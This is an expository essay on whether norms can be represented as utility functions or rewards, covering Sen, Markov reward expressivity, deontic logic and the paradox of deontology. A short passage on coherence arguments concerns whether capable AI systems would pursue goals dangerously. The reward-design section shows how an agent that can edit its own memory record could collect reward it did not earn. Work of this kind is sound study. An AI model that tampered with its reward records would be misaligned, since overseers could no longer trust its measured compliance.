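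Another of Sen's examples concerns who does the choosing. A guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led her to the most comfortable chair, but she wouldn't rush to take it herself, even though she would end up in the same chair either way.

Sen distinguished a culmination outcome, which is only the result of a choice, from a comprehensive outcome, which also includes how the choice was made. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different comprehensive outcomes, so the guest can rank the first below eating nothing and the second above it. Sen concluded that a suitably formulated theory of maximising can accommodate such preferences, but that the regularities assumed in standard models of rational choice would need significant modification. One such regularity is that someone who chooses an option from a large menu should still choose it after other options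 are removed. The guest violates this because she would take an apple when there are two, but would leave the same apple if it were the only one.

The same redescription would weaken Brown's argument. If each world includes the menu from which the agent chose it, no world can appear on two menus, and dominance never applies. Brown avoids this by letting any finite set of worlds be a menu for any agent, even if nobody could actually face that choice. He admits that this may be uncharitable to consequentializers and that restricting the possible choices might give them another way to answer his argument.

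Sen also pointed out that people may have to choose before they have finished judging the options. Their ranking then has gaps, which a utility function can't represent, because for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. They can still choose an option that no other option beats. Brown gives the example of promising to show someone a sight in Britain that is second to none. Taking them to Salisbury Cathedral keeps the promise if there is no fact about whether the cathedral or Stonehenge is more impressive, and nothing else surpasses the cathedral.

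### If any behaviour maximises something

All these repairs add something to the outcome, such as the act, the chooser or the menu. With enough additions, any behaviour maximises some utility function. If h* is the history of everything an agent has done, her behaviour maximises the function with u(h*) = 1 and u(h) = 0 for every other history. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a page from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, makes this point about any observed history. The construction also covers what the agent would have done in other situations if u assigns 1 to histories in which all her actions match her actual dispositions and 0 to the rest.

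Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this point to criticise a common argument about advanced AI. According to coherence arguments, an agent whose preferences violate conditions such as transitivity will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Some people concluded that capable AI systems would maximise expected utility and therefore pursue goals in a potentially dangerous way. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises Shah's reply in two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. Maximising some utility function therefore does not make behaviour goal-directed. Nor does it make an agent comply with norms or break them, since even someone who stops at red lights only on Tuesdays maximises some utility function.

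A series of trades that looks bad may still be what an agent wants. An essay on AI Impacts gives the example of someone who buys a round trip from an airline. She ends up where she started with less money, but she doesn't worry that she was exploited, because she cares about the journey as well as her final location.

According to the comment on Shah's essay, his argument is technically sound but misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021) also disagrees with Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. The claim in her title, that there is a force towards such behaviour, is weaker than a logical guarantee and so is compatible with the construction above.

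A more general reply is that a utility function can be informative if it is simple and makes predictions about new cases. Suppose a driver meets twenty red lights on empty roads, each with a wait of a different length. She can wait or go at each one, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible patterns of behaviour. A utility function over whole histories can fit any of them. Now suppose she loses 1 unit of utility for each minute of waiting and a fixed amount c for entering on red. Ignoring ties and collisions, she goes whenever the wait is longer than c minutes. Across all values of c, this allows only 21 patterns. If she waits eight minutes at one light and runs another to save two, no value of c fits her behaviour.

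Sometimes, however, a rule describes behaviour more simply than a utility function does. If a driver never enters an intersection on red, "never enter on red" is a shorter description than a function that assigns every history a number according to whether she entered on red. A utility function would be more useful if she began to make exceptions for long waits.

### What additive rewards can express

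Reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, restricts the form of the utility function in advance. The reward at each step normally depends on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on anything earlier. Such a reward is called Markov. The utility of a trajectory is then a sum:

u(τ) = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

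Here R is the reward and γ is a discount factor that usually makes later rewards count for less.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks a designer can express with such a reward. They considered environments with finitely many states and actions, and policies that fix one action for each state. A task could take three forms:

- A set of acceptable policies, each of which must have a higher expected total reward than every unacceptable policy. In the standard version, the acceptable policies must also tie.
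- A partial ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs uncompared.
- A partial ordering of trajectories of a given length.

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" considers tasks specified as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering over policies, or an ordering over trajectories. For each form, it proves that some task in some environment can't be expressed by any Markov reward. One example is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state is only the agent's position, no reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others. A less interesting example is a task that favours one of two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can express this preference because both policies must earn the same reward.

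How a reward function represents permission depends on whether all acceptable policies must earn the same total reward. Abel and colleagues describe a task with two states and two actions in which every policy is acceptable except the one that takes the second action in both states. A norm with this structure might let an official accept either of two gifts from a contractor, but not both. If accepting either gift alone must earn the same total as accepting neither, each gift adds zero reward, so accepting both earns that total too. If the totals can differ, the designer can subtract 1 for each gift. Accepting both then earns the lowest total, −2, but the official also loses 1 for accepting a single gift, which the norm permits.

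Abel and colleagues provide polynomial-time algorithms for checking whether a reward can express a given task. The algorithms turn the task into a set of linear inequalities and either find a suitable reward or show that none exists. However, some tasks can be expressed in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. The designer therefore has to know where the agent will operate, even if the task is the same everywhere.

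Abel and colleagues estimated how common inexpressible tasks are by sampling 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the proportion rose as the policies within a set became less alike. This shows that the negative result isn't limited to contrived examples, but random sets of policies are not norms, so it's unclear how often real norms would be inexpressible.

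### Treating two applicants alike

A small case shows where the difficulty comes from. An official assesses two applicants in turn and can apply standard a or standard b to each. The norm requires the same standard for both, so aa and bb comply while ab and ba do not. Let r₁(a) be the reward for applying a to the first applicant, r₂(a) the reward for applying it to the second, and so on, with any discount already included in r₂. Both compliant sequences must earn more than both mixed ones. In particular:

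r₁(a) + r₂(a) > r₁(a) + r₂(b)

r₁(b) + r₂(b) > r₁(b) + r₂(a)

Adding these inequalities gives

r₁(a) + r₁(b) + r₂(a) + r₂(b) > r₁(a) + r₁(b) + r₂(a) + r₂(b)

which is impossible, since the two sides are the same. The proof doesn't assume that aa and bb are equally good, so dropping the requirement that acceptable policies tie would not help. Abel and colleagues use the mirror image of this case in their own proof, with a task that requires each action in exactly one of two states.

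The contradiction arises because r₂ can't depend on what happened to the first applicant. If the state at the second decision includes the standard already used, the designer can give a reward of 1 when the second standard matches the first and 0 when it doesn't. The sequences aa and bb then each earn 1, while ab and ba earn 0.

Abel and colleagues chose not to study rewards that depend on history, partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length. Suppose a norm requires an official to choose one of two standards and apply it to every applicant. Before she reaches the twentieth applicant, she could have applied the two standards in 2¹⁹ = 524,288 different ways. But to reward compliance, it is enough to record which standard she applied to the first applicant and reward her each time she applies it again. Other norms require a record of more of the history,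 such as a norm that she treat each applicant like the most similar earlier one.

The memory also has to be stored where the agent can't alter it. If it is a note in the applicant's file that the official can edit, she can apply a to the first applicant, change the note to b, and earn the full reward for applying b to the second. This is the same problem as the solicitor's, because the reward depends on a trace of the earlier act.

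Later work supports this reading of the negative results. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that Abel and colleagues require the reward to be Markov in the same state space that defines the policies and trajectories. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) keeps the Markov restriction but allows several rewards at once, and proves that some combination of them can always characterise a set of deterministic policies. It doesn't give an algorithm for checking whether particular rewards exist.

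Using several rewards can help in the case of the two applicants. Let the first reward be 1 for applying b to the first applicant, −1 for applying b to the second, and 0 for applying a to either. Let the second reward be the negative of the first. If the official must keep both totals at 0 or above, both must equal 0, so only aa and bb are acceptable.

| Sequence | First total | Second total | Acceptable |
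|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| bb | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| ab | −1 | 1 | No |
| ba | 1 | −1 | No |

No memory is necessary, but the official is no longer maximising a single number. The two limits act as side constraints.

### From representation to reasoning

Rewriting works in both directions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that one can "Kantianize" utilitarianism by assuming that an act shows proper respect for humanity if and only if it maximises happiness. Similarly, a utility function u can be rewritten as the rule "do whatever maximises u". So even if a norm can be represented by a utility function, that alone is no reason to think agents should reason with utilities.

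Dreier accepts this symmetry and concludes that the two versions of a theory are only different notations, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Portmore, in *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, likewise criticizes textbooks for treating deontology and act-consequentialism as mutually exclusive. Critics reply that identical verdicts can have different explanations. W. D. Ross argued that even if breaking promises is bad, it is bad because it is wrong, so a consequentialist who explains the wrongness by the badness reverses the order. Brown sets this dispute aside by defining consequentialism only in terms of which acts are right, so his theorem can't settle it.

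An agent's reason for following a rule can matter when circumstances change. Suppose one driver stops at red lights because the law requires it, and another because she assigns a penalty of 1,000 to entering an intersection on red. They behave alike until the law changes to let drivers treat a red light as a stop sign. The first driver now stops and then goes, while the second still waits for green. They would still behave alike if her penalty applied only to entering on red illegally, but an observer could not have told from her earlier behaviour which penalty she had.

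Some philosophers rewrite rules as utilities for purely practical reasons. Seth Lazar does so to work out what a deontological theory implies when the agent lacks information. For example, a doctor must not treat a patient without consent but is unsure whether the patient has consented. If treatment has a benefit of 10 and violating the norm has a penalty of c, she should treat when 10 − pc > 0, or p < 10/c, where p is the probability that consent is missing.

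Her verdicts under certainty only show that c is greater than 10. With c = 11, she should treat even if there is a 90% chance that the patient has not consented. With c = 1,000, she should refuse if that chance is above 1%. Both values give the same verdicts as the rule whenever she knows whether the patient has consented, so to choose between them she needs a separate judgement about how serious the violation is.

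## Ranked worlds and explicit norms in deontic logic

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, has two main branches. One defines obligation by ranking the ways the world could be. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, calls these systems preference-based. The other branch consists of norm-based systems, which start from an explicit list of norms and a procedure for deriving obligations from it. According to Parent, preference-based systems are better for working out what to do after a violation, and norm-based systems are better for handling exceptions.

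Preference-based systems rank possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be, so unlike a world state it can include who did what and when. One world can therefore rank below another purely because of what someone did in it, as in the rankings of whole trajectories discussed earlier.

### Ideal worlds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes standard deontic logic as the most cited and studied system. In this system, O p means "p is obligatory". Relative to any given world, some worlds are acceptable, meaning that everything obligatory holds in them. O p is true if p holds in every acceptable world, p is permitted if it holds in at least one, and p is forbidden if it holds in none.

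By assumption, at least one world is always acceptable. O p and O ¬p (where ¬ means "not") can't both be true, because p would have to be both true and false in that world. Obligation also carries over to logical consequences, so if p can't be true without q, then O p implies O q. For example, someone who ought not to kill ought not to kill by strangling.

Ranking all worlds from best to worst and counting the best ones as acceptable yields standard deontic logic, provided that there is at least one best world. The logic can therefore be read as a theory about ranked worlds, but it uses only the top of the ranking.

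This causes trouble when someone has already broken a norm. Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, imagine the regulations for a holiday cottage. There must be no fence, but if there is one, it must be white. The second rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies when another obligation has been violated.

Suppose the owner has put up a brown fence. Let f stand for "there is a fence" and w for "there is a white fence". The first rule is O ¬f, and there are two obvious ways to write the second:

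- f → O w (if there is a fence, a white fence is obligatory). Since there is a fence, O w follows. But there can't be a white fence without a fence, so O f follows too, which contradicts O ¬f.
- O(f → w) (it is obligatory that any fence is white). This is true, but only because the acceptable worlds contain no fences. "It is obligatory that any fence is brown" is true for the same reason, so the second rule adds nothing to the first.

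The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the original puzzle of this kind in 1963. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go. These four statements seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. In the table, g stands for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them".

| If he goes, he ought to tell them | If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them | Result |
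|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O ¬t | Jones both ought to tell them and ought not to, a contradiction |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | The second conditional follows from O g |
| g → O t | ¬g → O ¬t | The first conditional follows from the fact that he doesn't go |

The remaining combination makes both conditionals redundant.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* sorts the proposed solutions to the paradox into several families, one of which adds times to the logic. Adding times helps if the second duty comes later than the violation, but sometimes the two coincide. In James Forrester's 1984 example, a moral code forbids killing but adds that anyone who kills ought to kill gently. A gentle murderer breaks the first rule and follows the second in a single act.

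### The best worlds where the condition holds

Prakken and Sergot say the failure occurs because standard deontic logic treats every world as either ideal or not. "If you kill, kill gently" means some non-ideal worlds are better than others. *Dyadic obligations* (2024) attributes a similar diagnosis to Bengt Hansson, Bas van Fraassen and David Lewis, who concluded that contrary-to-duty problems call for an ordering of worlds.

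In the approach that Hansson introduced in 1969 and Lewis developed, O(q | p) means "given p, it ought to be that q". It is true if q holds in all the best of the worlds where p holds. An unconditional obligation O q is true if q holds in all the best worlds overall.

In the cottage example, worlds without a fence rank first, those with a white fence second and those with a fence of another colour last. The best worlds overall have no fence, so O ¬f is true. The best worlds with a fence have a white one, so O(w | f) is also true. The two rules are now consistent, and the second is not vacuous, because "given a fence, it ought to be brown" is false. *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014) defines obligation directly by comparison, so that p carries an obligation to do q if "p and q" is preferable to "p and not q".

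A utility function could represent the cottage ranking with the numbers 2, 1 and 0 or with 100, 1 and 0, since only the order affects which obligations are true. The order alone may not settle a choice between risky options, as in the earlier choice about an umbrella.

Sierra and colleagues ranked worlds by something valuable, such as equality, and used the ranking to score norms by how well they promoted it. Deontic logicians often start with the norms instead and rank worlds by how few norms each one violates. A world with a white fence then ranks above one with a brown fence because of the regulations, whether or not white fences benefit anyone. An agent who maximises such a ranking complies with the norms, but the ranking doesn't show whether the norms are good.

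### Exceptions and violations

The philosopher John Horty objected that preference-based systems mishandle exceptions. For example, one rule of etiquette forbids eating with your fingers, but another requires it if you are served asparagus. If both rules hold, you don't eat with your fingers in the best worlds overall, but you do in the best worlds where you are served asparagus. You are therefore not served asparagus in the best worlds overall, so the exception for asparagus becomes a prohibition on serving it to you.

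The cottage rules have the same structure, but there the conclusion is correct because the regulations do forbid fences. The order of the worlds is therefore not enough to tell whether a second-best world involves a violation or a legitimate exception. To show the difference, Prakken and Sergot add a rule that a cottage by the sea may have a fence. An owner by the sea who puts up a fence has done nothing wrong, while an inland owner with a white fence has followed the colour rule but still broken the ban, and has to pay any fine for it.

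Parent distinguishes the cases by looking at the norms themselves. On his definition, one obligation overrides another if it applies in more specific conditions, the two can't both be fulfilled, and the general obligation could still be fulfilled in those conditions. You can eat asparagus without using your fingers, so the asparagus rule overrides the general rule against eating with your fingers. But the ban on fences can't be fulfilled when there is a fence, so the rule that any fence must be white doesn't override it.

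In Parent's ranking, a world doesn't count as violating an obligation if it complies with an overriding obligation. Eating asparagus with your fingers is then as good as eating something else with a fork, and the prohibition on asparagus disappears. On its own, this change would also remove the general rule against eating with your fingers, since you would do so in some of the best worlds. To avoid this, Parent adds a second ranking of worlds by how normal they are. The system is still based on preferences, but it needs a list of explicit norms as well as two rankings.

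### From a conditional duty to an actual one

The owner of the brown fence wants to know what she ought to do now. She has a fence, and given a fence, it ought to be white. It seems to follow that it ought to be white. Logicians call this step factual detachment:

p and O(q | p), therefore O q

The step is invalid in the Hansson–Lewis logic. O w is true only if the best worlds overall contain a white fence, but they contain no fence. Her putting up a fence doesn't change which worlds are best.

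The logic does allow a different step, deontic detachment:

O p and O(q | p), therefore O q

In Chisholm's case, deontic detachment gives Jones an obligation to tell his neighbours that he is coming, since he ought to go and ought to tell them if he goes. Factual detachment gives him an obligation not to tell them, since he isn't going. Accepting both steps without restriction brings the contradiction back, so most researchers favour one or the other.

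Each choice has a drawback. Under deontic detachment, Jones ought to announce a visit that he won't make. Under factual detachment, someone who is going to commit a murder ought to commit it gently, even though he could still decide not to commit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who reject factual detachment often accept a restricted form of it, in which p must be settled, for example because nobody can change it anymore. If the owner can still remove the fence, the restricted rule doesn't give her a duty to paint it. If nobody can remove it before Monday but she can paint it today, it ought to be white over the weekend.

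Under this solution, in the version of the logic that Prakken and Sergot begin with, O f is true and O ¬f is false if every world still open to the owner contains a fence, because the best of those worlds then contain one too. The logic therefore does not represent her as breaking the ban, although she may still owe a fine. Evaluating the ban at an earlier time, when she still had a choice, could recover the violation, but this means adding times to the logic.

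What counts as settled is also open to abuse, because an owner could decide to treat her fence as settled. Prakken and Sergot respond that a rule-maker doesn't have to accept the agent's view of what is settled. Someone deciding how to kill treats the killing as settled, but the prohibition on killing still applies.

Norm-based systems derive actual duties from conditional ones more directly. Parent and van der Torre (2017) list ten properties that they want any method of reasoning with norms to have, including factual detachment and the detection of violations. In *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015) give an example of a rule that contains its own sequence of remedies. A driver must not cause damage. If she does, she must compensate the victim, and if she fails to do that, she faces foreclosure. This rule still ranks the possibilities, but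 the ranking is written into the norm.

### What ought to be and what someone ought to do

"There ought to be no fence" doesn't mention anyone. To express norms about actions, logicians add an operator for "the owner brings it about that p". Two norms that sound alike then come apart:

- It ought to be that the owner does not bring about a fence.
- It ought to be that the owner brings it about that there is no fence.

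If the previous owner built the fence, the current owner has complied with the first norm by not building one, but she has to take the fence down to comply with the second.

Both formulas still begin with "it ought to be that". They rely on the idea, associated with Alexius Meinong and Chisholm, that what a person ought to do is whatever it ought to be that she does. Horty argued against a version of this idea with a gambling case. Someone has $5 and can either keep it or bet it. If she bets, she ends up with either $10 or nothing. Suppose worlds where she has more money are better. In the best world she has $10, which she can only get by betting, so it ought to be that she bets. But without more information, there is no reason to say she ought to bet.

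The driver at the empty junction is in a similar position. If she cares only about time and collisions, the best world is one where she goes through on red and hits nobody. By the best-worlds test, it therefore ought to be that she goes, even if the chance of a collision is one in two, because the test depends only on the best result an action could have and not on how likely that result is. An agent who followed this test would take every gamble whose best possible outcome was better than anything available by playing safe.

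Horty brought ideas from game theory, such as dominance, into deontic logic to compare actions instead. An action dominates another if it does at least as well whatever happens outside the agent's control, and better in at least one case. Betting is better if the bet wins and worse if it loses, so neither betting nor keeping the money dominates the other, and neither is obligatory on these grounds. If the agent knows the probabilities, she can also calculate expected utilities. With a 60% chance of winning, the bet is worth $6 on average, against $5 for keeping the money.

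Some critics doubt that the gambling case is specifically about action. Sven Danielsson argued that very similar problems arise where no agent is involved, and others have questioned whether the objection applies to non-standard accounts of "ought to be". Even so, the case shows that ranking worlds isn't enough to guide an agent who can only choose an action, which usually leaves several worlds possible.

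### Minimising weighted violations

Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, combine explicit norms with a ranking of decisions. They have autonomous systems in mind, such as self-driving cars that face conflicting norms and uncertain facts. ("Doxastic" means concerned with belief.)

A designer lists conditional norms such as "white is obligatory given a fence". An obligation is in force whenever its condition is true, so the logic allows factual detachment. Obligations and prohibitions apply only to single statements, and an obligation doesn't extend to a statement's consequences. For example, an obligation to have a white fence doesn't create an obligation to have a fence. The logic also allows dilemmas, in which the same thing is both obligatory and forbidden.

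Each norm has a positive whole number as its weight. An agent violates a conditional obligation if the condition is true and she doesn't do what it requires. She chooses the decision for which the total weight of the violated norms is lowest. For the cottage, suppose the ban on fences has weight 3 and the rule about colour has weight 1.

| Option | Cost from the ban | Cost from the rule about colour | Total |
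|---|---|---|---|
| No fence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White fence | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Brown fence | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The order is the same as in the Hansson–Lewis ranking, and would be for any positive weights, because a brown fence violates both norms and a white one violates only the ban. The owner can also use the penalties to decide what to do once she has a fence. If she can remove it today, she should, because the penalty is then 0. If she can't, she should paint it white, because a white fence has a penalty of 3 and a brown one has a penalty of 4. She still incurs the 3 because she is still breaking the ban.

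The weights begin to matter when norms conflict. Suppose another norm requires the owner to keep her dog off the road, and only a fence will stop the dog. If this norm has weight 2, going without a fence has a penalty of 2, compared with 3 for a white fence, and is still the best option. If it has weight 5, the penalty rises to 5, and she should put up a white fence.

Engesser and Ciabattoni suggest handling exceptions by giving more specific norms higher weights, but this can bring back Horty's problem. If the rule against eating with fingers has weight 1 and the rule to eat asparagus with fingers has weight 2, a diner with asparagus should use his fingers, which carries a penalty of 1, while using a fork carries a penalty of 2. But if he can refuse the asparagus, he should, because eating something else with a fork violates neither rule. The designer can avoid this by writing the exception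 into the first norm, so that it forbids eating with fingers only when there is no asparagus.

### Acting on beliefs

An agent may not know which norms apply. Engesser and Ciabattoni describe a self-driving car with an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. One norm, with weight 1, requires the car to move right if an emergency vehicle approaches. Another, with weight 2, forbids it to move right if a cyclist is there. The car correctly believes that the emergency vehicle is coming but has no belief about whether a cyclist is there.

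| Decision | Cost if there is no cyclist | Cost if there is a cyclist | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Don't move right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Objective optimisation uses the actual facts, so the car should move right if there is no cyclist and otherwise stay put. Subjective optimisation uses only the car's beliefs and assumes the worst case compatible with them, so the car should stay put either way. Engesser and Ciabattoni chose the worst case because the possibilities might not be equally likely, which makes a plain average unjustified. If the car knew that the chance of a cyclist was p, moving right would have an expected loss of 2p and would be the better choice whenever p was below one half. The worst-case rule is extremely cautious, because it keeps the car where it is even if p is one in a million.

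Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the two kinds of optimisation agree if every available decision is consistent with the facts and the problem is both local and truthful. In a local problem, the agent has a definite belief about whether each norm exists and whether its requirement is met, except where these are up to the agent. Each norm's condition must also be stated in terms of the agent's own beliefs. A problem is truthful if the agent's beliefs about everything outside its control are correct, though the agent may be ignorant of some facts.

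The car's original norms are not local, because they depend on whether a cyclist is actually there. Engesser and Ciabattoni rewrite them so that the car must move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and has ruled out a cyclist, and must not move right if it hasn't ruled one out. If there is no cyclist but the car is unsure, and both weights are set to 1, staying put now has a penalty of 0 and moving right has a penalty of 1 under either kind of optimisation.

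The agreement comes from changing what the norms require. The emergency vehicle is still stuck behind the car, but the car now complies perfectly. This can be a sensible design choice, since a machine can only follow instructions that depend on information it has. But a low violation count then means only that the car acted properly given its beliefs, and someone who cares how quickly ambulances arrive would have to measure that separately.

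For local problems, Engesser and Ciabattoni also show how to translate the choice efficiently into weighted MaxSAT, a standard optimisation problem in which a solver must satisfy some constraints and incurs a penalty for each of the others it violates. They have not yet implemented the translation or tested how well it scales.

### Rules with a quantity to minimise

Reversing the sign of the total cost gives a utility function, so the method is a form of utility maximisation. Engesser and Ciabattoni describe it as adopting "a sort of utilitarian perspective". The outcomes it ranks include which norms are in force and which the agent has broken, so its preferences can be act-based.

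The list of norms still contains information that the utility function alone does not. If the cottage authority repeals the ban on fences, the designer deletes one norm and the costs become 0, 0 and 1. Someone with only the original totals of 0, 3 and 4 could not work out the new ones without knowing which norm each part of the cost came from. The list also shows which violations a decision's cost comes from, which matters if different violations carry different fines.

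Many minor norms can together outweigh a more important one, as with the scores that Serramia and colleagues add up. The designer can prevent this by giving the important norm a weight greater than the sum of all the others. Unlike the solicitor with a large finite penalty, the agent looks only at the worst case, so it will then never risk breaking the priority norm if it has an option that certainly complies.

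Alternatively, the designer can exclude some actions from the set of possible decisions, which turns the norm into a side constraint. The two approaches differ when every available action would break the norm. An agent with a side constraint then has no action left to choose, while an agent that puts a very large weight on the norm chooses the violation that reduces utility the least.

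## Arguments over which basis an agent should use

The owner of the cottage might keep her garden free of fences because a fence would spoil the view, or because the regulations forbid one. Deontic logic can represent both attitudes, so it can't settle which she should have. Philosophers who argue about this mostly compare what an agent would do in difficult cases under each approach.

### What comparing states can settle

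Someone who judges norms by the states they lead to can explain what a norm is for. Drivers have to stop at red lights because collisions kill people, and a driver who knows this can tell when an exception makes sense, such as edging past a red light to let an ambulance through or crossing with care when the signal is stuck. A driver who knows only the wording of the rule needs someone to have thought of each exception in advance.

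Comparing states also gives an answer when norms conflict. Suppose a man has promised to meet a friend for lunch, and on the way he passes a child drowning in a pond. W. D. Ross held that people have several basic duties with no general order of priority, and must use their judgement when these clash. A man who compares states can explain that he should stop because a death is far worse than a missed lunch. But somebody still has to decide how bad each state is, and two people who disagree about whether to break a serious promise for a moderate benefit will probably disagree about the utilities too.

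Expected utility also helps when the agent lacks information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Frank Jackson's case of Jill, a doctor with three drugs for a patient's minor skin complaint. Drug A would relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. If a cure has utility 100, relief 90 and death −100, drug A has an expected utility of 90 and the others 0. Jill should prescribe A, although she knows it isn't the best drug for him. A rule such as "give the patient the best drug available" would forbid her from doing so.

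But the calculation needs probabilities, and James Lenman objected that people are clueless about most of the consequences of their actions. In the encyclopedia's example, picking up a pen with the left hand instead of the right could lead to more typhoons over the next thousand years. The evidence is the same for both hands, so it seems safe to ignore the typhoons, although philosophers dispute the principle behind this. Hilary Greaves thinks the serious difficulty arises when there is evidence on each side and nobody knows how to weigh it. Small errors then matter a lot. If an outcome has a utility of a million, an error of one in ten thousand in the agent's estimate of its probability changes her expected utility by 100. It is easier for an agent to check only whether an act is a lie.

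### One violation to prevent five

An agent that evaluates world states can count norm violations among the things that make a state bad. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), called a view of this kind a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejected it. In his example, a mob enraged by a crime will rampage through part of a town unless someone punishes a person they know to be innocent. Punishing that person would reduce the total number of rights violations.

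In a simpler version, five gunmen are each about to kill a different innocent person. An agent can stop them all only by killing a sixth innocent person herself. If every killing has a utility of −1, she gets −1 by killing and −5 by refusing, so she should kill. Nozick thought that the sixth person's rights are a side constraint on her actions, so she must refuse, because people are separate individuals, each with only one life. There is no larger social being that loses a little when the sixth person dies and gains more when the five survive. He left open whether the constraint could be violated to prevent a catastrophe.

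State-based assessment can also require more than most people think morality does. Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, imagines having the last ticket to a play that someone else would enjoy slightly more. Giving up the ticket leads to the better outcome, so a consequentialist has to do it, while a deontologist can consider it generous but optional.

Samuel Scheffler agreed that people may give their own projects extra weight, but he was puzzled by constraints. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), he asked how it can be rational to forbid a violation that would reduce the total number of equally bad violations. If killing innocent people is so terrible, fewer killings should be better than more. Philosophers call this problem the paradox of deontology. Scheffler later traced it to the ordinary idea that a rational person who wants a goal achieved should, other things equal, choose the option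 that achieves it better.

### Whether the agent's own violation counts for more

One common reply is that value can be agent-relative, so that a killing by the agent is worse from her point of view than a killing by somebody else. This is the special responsibility that Abe has for his own promises. Her utility function could be

u = −k × (killings by her) − (killings by others)

She gets −k if she kills and −5 if she refuses, so she refuses whenever k is above 5. With k = 10, however, she would kill one person to prevent eleven killings. Some defenders of constraints accept such a limit, but an absolutist can't.

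The reply has more trouble when all the violations would be the agent's own. Suppose she planted a bomb yesterday that will kill five people, and she can stop it only by killing a sixth. Refusing gives −5k and killing gives −k, so killing has the higher utility. Many people who accept constraints think she still must not kill the sixth person. She could give extra weight to what she does now, but a function with enough such adjustments reproduces the prohibition without explaining it.

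Agent-relative aims can also be self-defeating. Suppose Ada will break two promises next week unless Ben breaks one today, and Ben will break two next week unless Ada breaks one today. The table shows how many promises each breaks in total.

| | Ben keeps today's promise | Ben breaks today's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Ada keeps today's promise | Ada 2, Ben 2 | Ada 0, Ben 3 |
| Ada breaks today's promise | Ada 3, Ben 0 | Ada 1, Ben 1 |

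Whatever Ben does, Ada breaks fewer promises overall if she keeps today's promise. The same is true of Ben, so both keep today's promise and each breaks two, when they could have broken one each. Derek Parfit discussed cases with this structure in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), often about parents who each give priority to their own children. The result counts against aiming to minimise one's own violations, but not against a side constraint, because someone who follows a constraint isn't trying to keep any total low.

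Other philosophers therefore answer Scheffler by denying that a norm against killing expresses a goal. T. M. Scanlon gives the example of a man who betrays one friend to gain several others, and who hardly shows a high regard for friendship by doing so. Frances Kamm argued that people have a higher moral status if nobody may kill them even to prevent more killings, and that they have this status however many killings occur. Shelly Kagan replied that if killing to prevent more killings were permitted, people would have a different status, as people whom others must save.

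The potential victims might also prefer the opposite rule. If the six people in the gunmen case don't yet know which of them the agent would have to kill, each has a five in six chance of dying if she refuses and a one in six chance if she kills. A defender of constraints can say that rights don't depend on what people would choose in advance. This is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who already saw the norm as a way to protect people. The agent-relative function is still useful for describing someone who refuses, even though it doesn't show that she is right to refuse.

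### Letting outcomes choose the rules

A compromise is to use outcomes to select rules and then let the rules govern what people do. Rawls's account of punishment has this form, since the legislator considers effects and the judge considers what the accused did. Rawls also distinguished two views of rules. On the summary view, a rule records what has usually worked best, and anyone may set it aside when it fits the present case badly. On the practice view, rules define an activity. A batter with three strikes can't claim a fourth because it would be best on the whole, and Rawls thought that being best on the whole isn't enough to justify breaking a promise either. A ban on killing doesn't define an activity, so his argument fits promises and punishment better than Nozick's case.

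Brad Hooker's *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) extends the approach to morality in general. In his view, an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would have the best expected results were the overwhelming majority of each new generation to accept it. Those results include the effort of teaching the code, which keeps it fairly simple. The code also includes a rule requiring people to prevent disasters.

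A rule consequentialist can forbid killing one person to prevent five killings if people would often misuse the permission. Suppose they may kill whenever they believe that doing so will prevent five killings, and they are right with probability q. A correct judgement saves four lives on balance and a mistaken one costs a life, so each use of the permission saves, on average,

4q − (1 − q) = 5q − 1

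This is positive whenever people are right more than one time in five, so occasional mistakes aren't enough to justify the ban. The rule consequentialist has to claim that such judgements are nearly always wrong, or count other harms, such as people using the permission as a pretext and everyone else living in fear of them.

Rules may have an advantage when consequences are hard to foresee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the long-term effects of everyone following a procedure may be easier to predict than the effects of using it once, though how much easier is unclear.

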